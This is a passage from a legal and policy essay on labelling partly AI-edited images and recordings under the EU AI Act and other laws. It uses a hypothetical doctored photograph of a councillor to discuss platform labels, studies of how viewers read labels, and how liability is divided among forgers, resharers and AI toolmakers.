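4. The content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. Viewers would take the picture for an unaltered photograph and would believe that the councillor held money.

The picture is a deepfake because of its effect on viewers, and it doesn't matter that only 2% of the pixels changed. The editor's intention doesn't matter either, because the Commission treats the fourth condition as objective. Removing a passer-by or correcting the colours would usually be too minor to count, but the Commission is stricter about journalistic pictures, where substantial AI editing of the background may be enough.

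A mixed file can meet the fourth condition by falsely appearing either authentic or truthful. The Commission defines authenticity by a file's source and how it was made, and truthfulness by whether its content is correct. If AI sharpens a blur in a picture into the folder that the councillor really held, the picture is truthful but not authentic. It could count as a deepfake on that ground alone, unless the sharpening was a minor enhancement.

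Deployers must also consider everyone they could reasonably expect to see the file, including children and people who know little about AI, but they need not foresee every later reshare. If a satirical newsletter sends the envelope picture only to subscribers who know it is a joke, the picture may not be a deepfake, and a stranger who reposts it publicly does not change the newsletter's obligations. Openly satirical or artistic deepfakes still need a disclosure, but it can be less intrusive.

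### Who has to add the label

The person who used the AI editor must label the content, unless they were acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The guidelines list individuals who make deepfakes for themselves and spread them on social media as an example of excluded use. This reverses the May draft, which, as quoted by the blog ravinote (2026), did not treat a deepfake that someone made publicly available as a purely personal matter.

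A rival's campaign must label the envelope picture if its staff made it, but a resident with a grudge who made it at home has no such duty. A first poster who had no control over the AI editing isn't a deployer, and neither are the two large accounts or the platform. So the picture could reach a million people without anyone breaking the rule on visible labels. The only compulsory sign of AI would be the editing tool's hidden mark. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve such marks, and tests of uploads have shown that platforms often lose them.

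The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap. It requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, and its list of possible measures includes prominent markings on deceptive images, sound and video. This measure is not limited to AI-made content, so it could cover hand-painted banknotes. But it is only one option for managing risk across a whole service, and it does not require platforms to label any particular picture.

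### The code of practice and the "modified" icon

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code that turns the two duties into practical steps. Companies can show that they comply with the duties by following the code, but signing it is not enough. By 18 November it had 266 signatories (European Commission, 2026). Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers but not the one for deployers.

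Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), providers mark pictures, sound and video with digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer a detection tool, generally free. An AI editor should keep any metadata it recognises in the file a user uploads, so a signed history from the photographer's camera ought to survive the edit. But the code only encourages providers to record what kind of change they made, such as removing an object, and lets them decide whether the detection tool shows where the change is. The tool may therefore report only that AI generated or manipulated the councillor's picture, as it would for a wholly invented scene.

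The code offers three free icons for visible labels, all built around the capital letters "AI". One adds "generated" for content that is entirely AI-made, another adds "modified" for content that AI partly changed, and deployers can add their own text to a plain third version. The law firm Philip Lee gives two examples for "modified": an authentic photograph with a politician's face swapped in, and a photograph of an empty flat that AI has furnished.

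In the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling, the drafters dropped a shared taxonomy of AI-generated and AI-assisted content (European Commission, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The final pair of icons restores a simpler version of that distinction, with a separate icon for mixed artifacts. User tests in several member states supported this distinction, since people noticed and understood the icons better when they carried a word such as "modified". Deployers can use a different label if it meets the same standards, and using the icon does not in itself prove compliance (CADE, *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*).

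The code also adapts the label to the kind of file:

| File | Where the label goes | How it can show a partial edit |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | On the picture, for example in the top right corner | The word "modified", and optionally what AI changed |
| Video | At the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at intervals | Optionally, the icon stays on screen during the altered part |
| Sound | A short spoken notice at the start, with reminders in long recordings | Optionally, the notice describes the change |
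| Text | Near the headline or at the top | The label may cover only the altered part |

The best label for the councillor's phone call would be something like "AI changed the words 'did agree' in this recording". A general notice that AI had altered the recording would also satisfy the code, but listeners would not know which part of the 60 seconds had been changed.

Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label is meant to inform people about AI's role in the content, not to tell them how trustworthy it is. The deepfake test depends on whether a file misleads, but the resulting label describes how the file was made. A viewer who knew the law could infer from a compulsory "modified" icon that the picture is misleading. Most viewers won't know the law, and the inference would fail anyway once companies started adding the icon to harmless edits as a precaution.

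Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents Meta's signing of the code as a continuation of labelling work the company announced in February 2024. Meta also warned against a growing variety of labels "overwhelming people", according to the company statement quoted in PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026).

### Partial edits in four other legal systems

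California, China, India and South Korea also have labelling laws, with different definitions of what they apply to. The table covers California's AI Transparency Act as amended in 2025, China's labelling measures of March 2025 and its earlier rules on "deep synthesis", India's information technology rules as amended in February 2026, and South Korea's AI Basic Act.

| Place | What brings a partial edit within the law | Main exemptions | Start |
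|---|---|---|---|
| California | Pictures, sound and video that a large provider's system "created or altered" | Text; systems with a million monthly users or fewer; films, television and games that users did not make | 2 August 2026 for providers, January 2027 for large platforms, January 2028 for camera makers |
| China | Content that AI generated or synthesised, including face swaps and other significant changes to a person's identity features | A user may ask for a file without a visible label, after accepting the duty to label it | 1 September 2025 |
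| India | Pictures, sound and video that somebody "created, generated, modified or altered" by computer so that they appear real | Routine or good-faith editing that does not materially change substance, context or meaning | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea | Generative AI output that people would find hard to tell from reality | Users who are not AI businesses; a lighter disclosure for artistic work | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

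India's wording is the closest to the idea of a material edit and does not depend on AI, so it would cover banknotes painted with ordinary software but not AI noise reduction. California's law is much more technical. It requires a provider to put a hidden disclosure in the content its system creates, but the visible disclosure is optional for the user, so the person who made the envelope could decline it.

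China has no general exclusion for private individuals who post AI content. They must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Platforms then label a post as AI-generated if the file's metadata shows it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform has found only traces. These labels express uncertainty about AI use better than the EU's icons do, but neither shows whether the change mattered. South Korea puts the labelling duty on AI businesses, so a private person who posts the envelope picture would be exempt there too.

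### What platforms label

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second video of President Joe Biden, edited from genuine footage. In the original, from October 2022, Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had shown him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. The user looped the moment so that he seemed to touch her repeatedly, and called him a paedophile in the caption. Meta left the post up because its rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This video used no AI, and it changed what Biden appeared to do, not what he said.

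The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, upheld Meta's decision in February 2024 but called its rule on manipulated media incoherent. It said Meta had focused on how content was made instead of which harms it wanted to prevent. The Board recommended that the rule cover audio as well as video, and faked actions as well as faked speech, whatever the technique. It also wanted Meta to label manipulated content that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

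Meta accepted much of this in April 2024 and settled on two kinds of label. "Made with AI" would go on pictures, video and sound if Meta detected standard signs of AI or the uploader disclosed its use. A more prominent label would go on digitally created or altered content, whether or not AI was used, that had a high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter.

Meta's first label, "Made with AI", soon appeared on real photographs, sometimes after the photographer had used an AI tool to remove a speck. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a basketball picture he had taken decades earlier. On 1 July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, while keeping it in view for content that AI had generated. The move spared photographers a visible label on their edited pictures, but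 it also hid the label on files like the councillor's picture. After that, only the high-risk label could warn people who did not open the menu, and someone at Meta would have to notice the picture to apply it.

YouTube's disclosure rule, introduced in March 2024, is closer to the idea of materiality. Creators must disclose realistic content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. Beauty filters, colour adjustment and background blur need no disclosure. YouTube normally puts the notice in the expanded description, and adds a more prominent one on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as health, news and elections.

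TikTok requires a label on realistic content that AI has generated or "significantly edited". Its examples of significant editing include making the main subject do or say something they did not, and swapping a face. It exempts minor corrections. Adding the envelope should count as significant editing because it makes the councillor appear to do something they did not do, even though it leaves their face and body untouched. TikTok also prohibits some misleading AI content even if it is labelled.

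Practice falls short of these rules. In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms left about two in five uploads unlabelled, even though these files were wholly AI-made and so easier to label than partly AI-made ones. Google Messages shows a file's recorded history instead of a platform's label, but it can display only the history that survives in the file.

### How people read the labels

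Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China which posts they would describe with each of nine labels. "AI generated", "Generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" best matched AI-made content, whether or not it was misleading, while "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" best matched misleading content, whether or not it was made with AI. Adding "AI" to "Manipulated" therefore shifts the label's meaning from deception towards how the content was made.

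Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of AI labels on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

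Their second experiment comes closest to testing "edited" against "generated". Some participants read a definition of the label, ranging from AI only making the text clearer to AI choosing the subject and writing the whole article. Readers without a definition reacted much as if AI had done everything, while the milder definitions reduced the label's negative effect. The experiment used headlines, so the result may not carry over to photographs. It still supports the separate "modified" icon and helps explain the photographers' anger at "Made with AI".

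Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on AI-generated images and videos in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. All the labels reduced belief in the posts' claims, but those stating only that AI had made the content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Dilrukshi Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made participants more likely to think that AI had been involved, but did not significantly change their intention to like, comment or share. These results are discouraging for the councillor, whose problem is the two large accounts that reshared the picture.

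Labels can also affect the posts that don't carry them. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed headlines to 5,271 people, some of whom saw warnings on a portion of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that had them, but people who saw warnings rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw none did. In a further experiment with 1,568 people, this effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

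Their warnings were about falsehood, not AI, but people may be tempted to draw the same inference from AI labels, and it is partly reasonable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures are AI-altered and that platforms label 61 of them, the rate in the September test, without labelling any unaltered pictures. Then 39 of the remaining 939 pictures are altered, or about 4%, compared with 10% of all the pictures. As with missing records, though, that average is a poor guide to a picture whose forger removed the mark.

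### Does a label cure the harm?

The House of Lords considered a version of this question in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995). The News of the World had printed pictures showing the faces of the actors Anne Charleston and Ian Smith on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The two actors played the respectable Madge and Harold Bishop in the soap opera *Neighbours*. The newspaper asked in a large headline what Harold was up to with Madge, and explained in the article that a computer game had put the actors' faces on other people's bodies without the actors' knowledge.

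The actors accepted that the article as a whole did not defame them. They argued that many readers look only at the headlines and pictures, and that those readers would have drawn a defamatory conclusion. The Lords rejected this because libel law gives a publication a single meaning, the one an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from all of it, so the pictures could not be separated from the words beside them. Lord Nicholls warned that publishers of defamatory headlines were taking a risk, because an ordinary reader might not notice an inconspicuous correction further down the article and would be even less likely to notice one on a continuation page.

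*Charleston* suggests that a good explanation can remove the defamatory meaning of a composite picture. The newspaper told readers which part was false and that the actors had nothing to do with it. The "modified" icon is a much weaker explanation, because the councillor's constituents could suppose that AI had only brightened the street. A caption reading "The councillor was holding a folder; the money was added with AI" would be enough, provided that it stayed with the picture. If one of the large accounts crops it off, its followers see no explanation, and a court would have to judge the meaning of the version they saw.

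Point 96 of the EU guidelines advises that a label should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal. This appears to contradict *Charleston*, but the two are compatible if the test for illegality depends on the law in question. A label gives no general immunity, and it would not change the legality of the Commission's example, an image that may show child sexual abuse. Defamation is different because the claim depends on what readers understand from the content, including its label. A platform that ignored a clear caption when assessing a libel complaint would misjudge the content, whatever point 96 seems to advise.

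Even a clear and visible warning may not undo the effect of the picture. In three experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral wrong. Many of those warned that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person, including participants who believed the warning. The reasonable reader in *Charleston* takes in the whole page and drops the false impression, but some of the councillor's voters would read the caption, accept it and still associate the councillor with the envelope.

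## Dividing responsibility among the people who made the file

A councillor whose voters remember the banknotes despite a label has suffered a loss that somebody may have to answer for. The obvious candidate is the forger, the person with the AI editor. The argument for stopping there is simple:

1. The harm exists only because of the synthetic part of the picture.
2. Whoever adds the harmful part is responsible for the harm.
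3. So the forger alone answers for it.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the forger is responsible, not that nobody else is. The premises are also doubtful. The harm depends on the envelope, but a picture of an envelope alone would incriminate nobody. The harm also exists "only because of" the genuine press photograph, which identifies the victim and makes the lie believable.

The second premise fails in two ways. If a stranger reposts a satirical page's joke without the page's name, the stranger misleads the voters, although the page added the false part. Someone with a large account who knowingly shares the false picture adds nothing to the file, yet few people would excuse them.

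It may also be unclear who added the harmful part. Someone who asks an AI tool only to sharpen a blurry frame may get back an invented object, as happened with Alex Pretti's phone. Or the tool's maker may have chosen the false content before any user did, for example by including a button marked "put cash in their hand".

### Causal shares

Another approach is to measure how much each of the five parties contributed. Suppose the harm requires the photograph, the edit, the first posting and at least one of the two reshares. Courts often start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. By that test neither resharer caused the harm, because it would still have happened through the other's reshare.

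The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern avoid this result in *Responsibility and Blame* with a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Anyone who was a cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

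The councillor would not have been harmed if the photographer, the forger or the first poster had not acted, so each scores 1. The harm depends on either of the two large accounts only if the other does not share the file. That requires one change to what happened, so each account scores 1/2.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a joint effort, gives shares that add up to 1. The method is to imagine the five parties joining one at a time, in each of the 120 possible orders, and to credit the harm each time to the party whose arrival makes it possible. Each large account gets the credit only when it joins fourth, after the three essential parties and before the other account. That happens in 6 orders for each account, so each account's share is 6 ÷ 120, or 0.05. The three essential parties divide the remaining 0.90 equally.

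The last column of the table measures harm by the number of people misled, rather than treating it as all-or-nothing. Here the first account is assumed to reach 600,000 people and the second 400,000 others. For each person misled, the deception depends on four parties, who each get a quarter of the responsibility.

| Party | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley, harm all or nothing | Shapley, harm per person misled |
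|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Forger | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| First poster | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| First large account | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Second large account | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The innocent photographer ranks equally with the forger in all three columns. More careful arithmetic cannot change this, because the harm depends on both in the same way.

The shares also change with choices unrelated to anyone's conduct. Counting the people misled, instead of treating the harm as a single event, raises the two accounts' combined Shapley share from 0.10 to 0.25. Adding the AI tool's maker and the platform as two more essential parties lowers the forger's share from 0.30 to 0.19. If a hundred large accounts had shared the picture instead of two, Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each only 1/100, so an account would seem to be excused because many others shared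 the picture too.

One way to distinguish the photographer's responsibility from the forger's is to ask whether each person's act was normal. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition of causality that takes account of normality, which is known to affect what people call a cause. Photographing a councillor in the street is normal, while painting banknotes into the councillor's hand is not. This distinction matches most people's judgement, but it leaves the resharers' responsibility unclear, since sharing pictures without checking them is normal too.

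### Knowledge, foreseeability and duty

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. Only the marksman with the live bullet caused the death and has a responsibility of 1. But before firing, each had a one in ten chance of having the live bullet, so each has a blame of 1/10. A person's blame is their expected responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting.

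The table applies this to the councillor's case, with invented beliefs for each party. The harm is that voters falsely believe the councillor took money.

| Party | Belief before acting | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | A 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will turn the picture into a successful smear | 0.0001 |
| Forger | An 80% chance that someone will post the picture and a large account will spread it | 0.80 |
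| First poster | Certain that the picture is false; a 60% chance that a large account will spread it | 0.60 |
| First large account | Certain that the picture is false; a 50% chance that the other account shares it too | 0.75 |
| Second large account | A 2% chance that the picture is false; a 50% chance that the other account shares it too | 0.015 |

For the first large account, the calculation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½, or 0.75. The second account gets 2% of that, or 0.015, so the results for two parties with identical causal shares differ by a factor of 50.

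One objection is that measuring blame by what people believed rewards those who avoid finding out. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known. They note that legal theories differ on whether to judge people by what they knew, what they should have known or what they learned afterwards. If the second large account belongs to a newspaper whose picture desk could have found the press photograph in a minute, it seems right to judge the newspaper by what it should have known, which puts its blame close to 0.75. What it learns afterwards also matters, because leaving the picture up once somebody has sent it the original is a new decision.

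Foreseeability alone would make too many people responsible. Every press photographer now knows that an AI tool can alter any picture of a politician, and so can foresee some forgery. Photographers are not to blame, mainly because they have no duty to withhold accurate pictures, and the public would be worse off if they withheld them.

Chockler and Halpern's definitions also deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. A fact-checker who posts the envelope picture to expose it knows that it is false and may expect some viewers to remember the banknotes anyway, so the measure would give the fact-checker a good deal of blame. Distinguishing the fact-checker from a malicious resharer requires considering why the fact-checker posted the picture and whether there was a safer way to do it, such as printing a large "false" across the image.

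### Many hands

Sometimes nobody is much to blame. Suppose the photographer's picture is blurry, a colleague asks an AI tool to sharpen it, and the tool turns the folder into something that looks like an envelope. The colleague doesn't notice, the first poster trusts the colleague, and the large accounts trust the poster. The councillor suffers the same harm, but everybody acted much as people usually do.

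The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of *many hands*. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person did, knew and could have done. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for acts they could not have prevented, and blaming the whole group equally, because that ignores the differences between its members.

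*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) applied the idea to software, which teams write from parts that other people supplied. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability in the context of machine learning. Besides many hands, the barriers are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without answering for it. Any of these three could serve as an excuse for the sharpened picture.

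Thompson's method doesn't help the councillor in this version, because nobody, judged fairly, is much at fault. Nissenbaum's remedies suit it better. One is to set clear standards of care in advance, so that failing to compare a sharpened picture with its original would count as a fault. Another is strict liability for defective software, which makes a company pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Strict liability doesn't identify a wrongdoer, but it gives the victim someone to claim from and the company a reason to prevent the error.

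### One loss, several defendants

Courts routinely divide responsibility without a formula. When several wrongdoers cause a single loss that can't be divided, the traditional rule is *joint and several liability*. The victim can recover the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can then claim contributions from the others. In England, under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a judge sets those contributions at what is just and equitable given each person's responsibility for the damage.

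Suppose a court values the councillor's loss at £100,000 and assigns 70% of the responsibility to the forger, 20% to the first poster and 10% to the first large account, which knew the picture was false. Under joint and several liability, the councillor can collect the full £100,000 from the large account, which must then pursue the others for £90,000. If each defendant owes only their own share, the councillor gets £10,000 from the account, £20,000 from the poster and nothing from the forger if nobody can find them. The rule therefore determines whether the councillor or the other defendants bear the risk that the forger can't be found.

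Since 1986, each defendant in California has owed only their own share of non-economic loss, which includes injury to reputation, but each is still liable for the whole economic loss. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people who commit intentional wrongs cannot use this limit. A careless resharer could therefore pay much less than one who intended the harm, even if both contributed equally to it.

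It isn't always clear whether the loss can be divided. The two large accounts have different followers, so damage to the councillor's reputation may be divisible by audience. But if the councillor then loses an election by 200 votes, nobody can say which account's followers made the difference, so that loss is indivisible.

### Repeating a false accusation

In defamation law, a person who repeats an accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it. Under this *repetition rule*, a large account that shared the picture has to prove that the councillor took money, not just that somebody else had posted the picture. Lord Devlin explained in *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964) that adding "I have been told that" to a libel does not help, so a caption such as "No idea if this is real" would be weak protection.

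The first poster may also have to pay for harm caused by resharing. In *McManus v Beckham* (2002), the owners of a memorabilia shop alleged that Victoria Beckham had told customers the shop sold a fake autograph of her husband, and that the press had reported her remarks. The English Court of Appeal let them seek damages for harm caused by the press reports too. The test was whether she knew, or should have realised, that there was a significant risk that others would repeat her remarks. Someone who posts a shocking picture of a local politician a week before an election could hardly deny such a risk.

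English law now protects some minor participants. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a court cannot hear a claim against somebody who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement unless it is not reasonably practicable to sue someone who was. If the forger is anonymous, the councillor might meet that condition.

American law protects resharers much more. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), no "provider or user" of an online service counts as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. According to CommLawBlog's *Roommates.com decision may limit Section 230 protection from defamation suits* (2007), the original writer or poster can be liable, while those who repost are immune from nearly any civil suit. The two large accounts could therefore spread the envelope picture even if they knew it was false, as long as their own captions did not add a false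 accusation.

### The deleted "not"

The same blog post described the immunity as unaffected by a website owner's edits. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, narrowed it in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing. It required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then filtered listings by their answers. Fair housing groups argued that this broke discrimination law.

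Roommates.com replied that the subscribers had supplied the information. The court held that a website also becomes a developer of content "if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". The site had written the unlawful questions, made people answer them and used the answers to hide listings, so it had no immunity for these acts. It kept its immunity for a blank box where subscribers could write whatever they liked, because it had neither asked for discriminatory comments nor shaped them.

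To show which edits make a website operator responsible for a user's content, the court imagined a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork". An operator who corrects the spelling or trims the message remains immune for any illegality the edit did not cause, but one who removes the word "not" turns an innocent message into a libel and is responsible for it. As in *Masson*, the size of the edit is irrelevant, but here the test is whether the edit helped to make the content unlawful.

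The judges also explained an earlier case, *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a newsletter editor published an email falsely accusing somebody of owning stolen art. The editor was immune if the sender had offered the email for publication, because the editor was then only deciding whether to block it. If the editor did not believe the sender had offered it, publishing it was the editor's own act. In the councillor's case, the first poster's immunity could depend on how they got the envelope picture. A poster who took it from a private joke between friends would have a much weaker claim to immunity than one who received it from the forger for posting.

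### When the tool makes the false part

The closest modern match to the deleted "not" is a platform's automatic enhancement of uploads. If a user uploads the genuine press photograph and the platform's AI turns the folder into an envelope, the platform has made an innocent picture defamatory.

The rule is harder to apply when the user types "replace the folder with an envelope of banknotes". The tool's maker can argue that the lie came from the user and that the software is a neutral tool, as useful for honest edits as for forgeries. *Roommates.com* partly supports this argument, because the court approved immunity for a dating site on which a prankster had built a false profile of an actress. But the dating site displayed what the prankster entered, whereas an AI editor draws an envelope that nobody supplied.

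Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, took the second view in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. Investors had lost money after Facebook and Instagram advertisements drew them into a "pump and dump", in which fraudsters talk up cheap shares and then sell their own. According to the complaint, Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had expanded the fraudsters' claims into new text and images. Seeborg reasoned that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Eric Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026). By the same reasoning, the company that runs the AI editor would have created the envelope, even though a user asked for it.

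In *Suddeth v. Meta*, which Seeborg decided on the same day, fraudsters had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to fake endorsements, and the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg found Meta immune because choosing an audience for someone else's lie does not help to create it. Under the two rulings, the company whose AI drew the envelope in the councillor's case could be liable, while the platform that showed it to a million people could be immune.

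The investors in *Bouck* still lost. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) reports that claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud survived the March ruling. Seeborg dismissed the case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the false statements, the suit was about misstatements that led people to buy shares, and a federal statute bars such suits from being brought under state law. In July another judge in the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. That statute would not affect a libel claim, so the reasoning about immunity may matter more for the councillor than it did for the investors.

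Lawyers disagree about how far to take the Meta ruling. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call the idea that the output can be Meta's own creation unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit. They argue that the judge could have stopped at finding that Meta contributed materially to the advertisements. The difference matters because a company that helps with somebody else's lie is in a different legal position from one that tells it. Part of the ruling, reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), relies on an earlier case against Meta, *Forrest*. The court in that case accepted that optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract more engagement could be enough to lose immunity. For pictures, that goes too far if it includes brightening a scam advertisement, because brightening has little to do with what makes the advertisement unlawful.

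*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from another law firm, Crowell, describes the lower courts as divided, with *Forrest* and *Bouck* on one side and *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) on the other. But in *Ryan* the platform had used generative AI to moderate users' posts. The three decisions can all be right if the law distinguishes an AI that decides whether to remove a picture from an AI that draws part of it.

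Losing immunity also does not by itself make a company liable. An elected American politician who sues faces the same burden as Masson, and it is unclear what a company "knows" when its software draws an envelope on request. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg rejected this argument, writing that "it does not now get to claim it had no idea". Goldman thinks this is too quick, because companies now leave much of their screening to machines and the judge did not explain when that amounts to deliberate blindness.

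In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's libel claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. A forger who asks an AI to put an envelope in a picture also knows that the result is false, so a claim against the toolmaker would probably have to rest on the picture's later spread.

Disputes over sexual images made with Grok raise the same question of how to divide responsibility between user and toolmaker. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, Grok's maker, xAI, has sued a user for breaking its terms while defending a claim in London that the developer should be held responsible.

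### Provider, deployer and platform in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives providers a duty to mark and deployers a separate duty to label. The European Commission defines a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and for how it is used, even if they have no technical control over it. If a rival's campaign instructs its employees, or freelancers under its control, to make the envelope picture, the campaign is the deployer, not the workers.

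Under the AI Act, however, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. A campaign could therefore ask an agency for "something about the councillor and money", avoid discussing methods and leave the labelling duty with the agency. The campaign could still be liable in defamation for publishing the result, but the many-hands problem can return even when the law gives each party separate duties.

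Other laws add further duties. A broadcaster that shows a deepfake made by a private individual may have to label it under media rules, but that does not make the broadcaster a deployer. If a deepfake shows an identifiable living person, the deployer also needs a legal basis under data protection law and must respect that person's rights over their image or voice. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms that host other people's files are generally not liable for illegal content until they know of it, and must then act quickly to remove it.

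None of these marks identifies the forger. Under point 94 of the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty concerns how content came about, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator for that purpose. This restriction protects a dissident who edits a protest photograph as well as a person who smears a councillor. To find out who typed the instruction, the councillor would need account records from the toolmaker or the platform, probably through a court order.

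### The new Product Liability Directive

Nissenbaum's proposal of strict liability for software is about to become law across the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classes software, including software used online, as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A person who suffers damage has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers only products that first go on sale or come into use after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

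The directive suits a chain of several parties. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a company whose product is defective cannot reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the damage. The maker of a defective AI editor could not owe less because a forger was also involved, nor could it exclude its liability in its terms of use.

But the directive would do little to help the councillor, because it covers only certain kinds of damage. The table shows how it might treat various losses if a defect in an AI editor caused them.

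| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The councillor's damaged reputation | No | Not among the listed kinds of damage |
| Income lost with the council seat | No | Pure economic loss |
| Publication of a private scene | No | A privacy infringement does not trigger liability by itself |
| Depression that a doctor has diagnosed | Yes | Medically recognised damage to psychological health |
| A private car that an angry voter sets on fire | Yes | Damage to property |
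| The only copies of family photographs, which the editor overwrites with altered versions | Yes | Destruction or corruption of data |
| A press photographer's archive, overwritten in the same way | No | Data used for professional purposes |

Losses that result from the listed kinds of damage can also count. If depression kept the councillor from working, for example, the lost income would count because it resulted from the illness. People can still claim for the excluded losses under other laws, including defamation.

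The councillor would also have to show that the editor was defective. The envelope picture cannot be the defective product, because the directive excludes the content of digital files. An editor that draws banknotes on request works as its maker intended, so the councillor would have to argue that it lacked a safeguard. The directive requires a product to be as safe as the public is entitled to expect in reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". One recital describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A smear is predictable but often unlawful, so a court could well decide that a general-purpose editor is not defective merely because it allowed one.

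The directive fits the sharpened picture better. Removing blur is a use the tool's maker expects, and a tool that replaces a folder with an envelope without any notice to the user has arguably failed at that task. A warning that results may be inaccurate would not by itself make a defective tool safe. The manufacturer is therefore most exposed to liability where the many-hands problem is worst, when no user intended the change. The victim must still have suffered one of the kinds of damage the directive lists.

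Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. If the forger used such an editor on a home computer, there would be no manufacturer to sue under the directive and probably no account records to identify the forger. In England, the councillor would then have claims only against the people who published the picture. In the United States, Section 230 would probably rule out most of those claims.

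## Real people in fabricated sexual images

The councillor can produce the press photograph to show that the envelope is fake. But a fabricated sexual image of a real person can hurt that person even when every viewer knows it is false.

Fabricated sexual images of real people are also the clearest case of harm caused by combining material. A portrait from someone's social media page harms nobody, and a sexual scene doesn't humiliate any particular person unless it shows one. The harm comes from joining a real person to a scene that never happened. The EU's new ban on tools for making such images, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the same distinction. For images of adults, it covers only realistic material that shows an identifiable person.

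### The objection that nothing real was exposed

Leaking an intimate photograph exposes the subject's body and usually betrays their trust. Fabricating one does neither, because the act never took place and the body is someone else's or generated by a model. Viewers who know the image is fabricated form no new beliefs about the person, true or false. On this view, a fabricated image is at worst a lie, which defamation law already covers, and a clearly labelled one is merely offensive.

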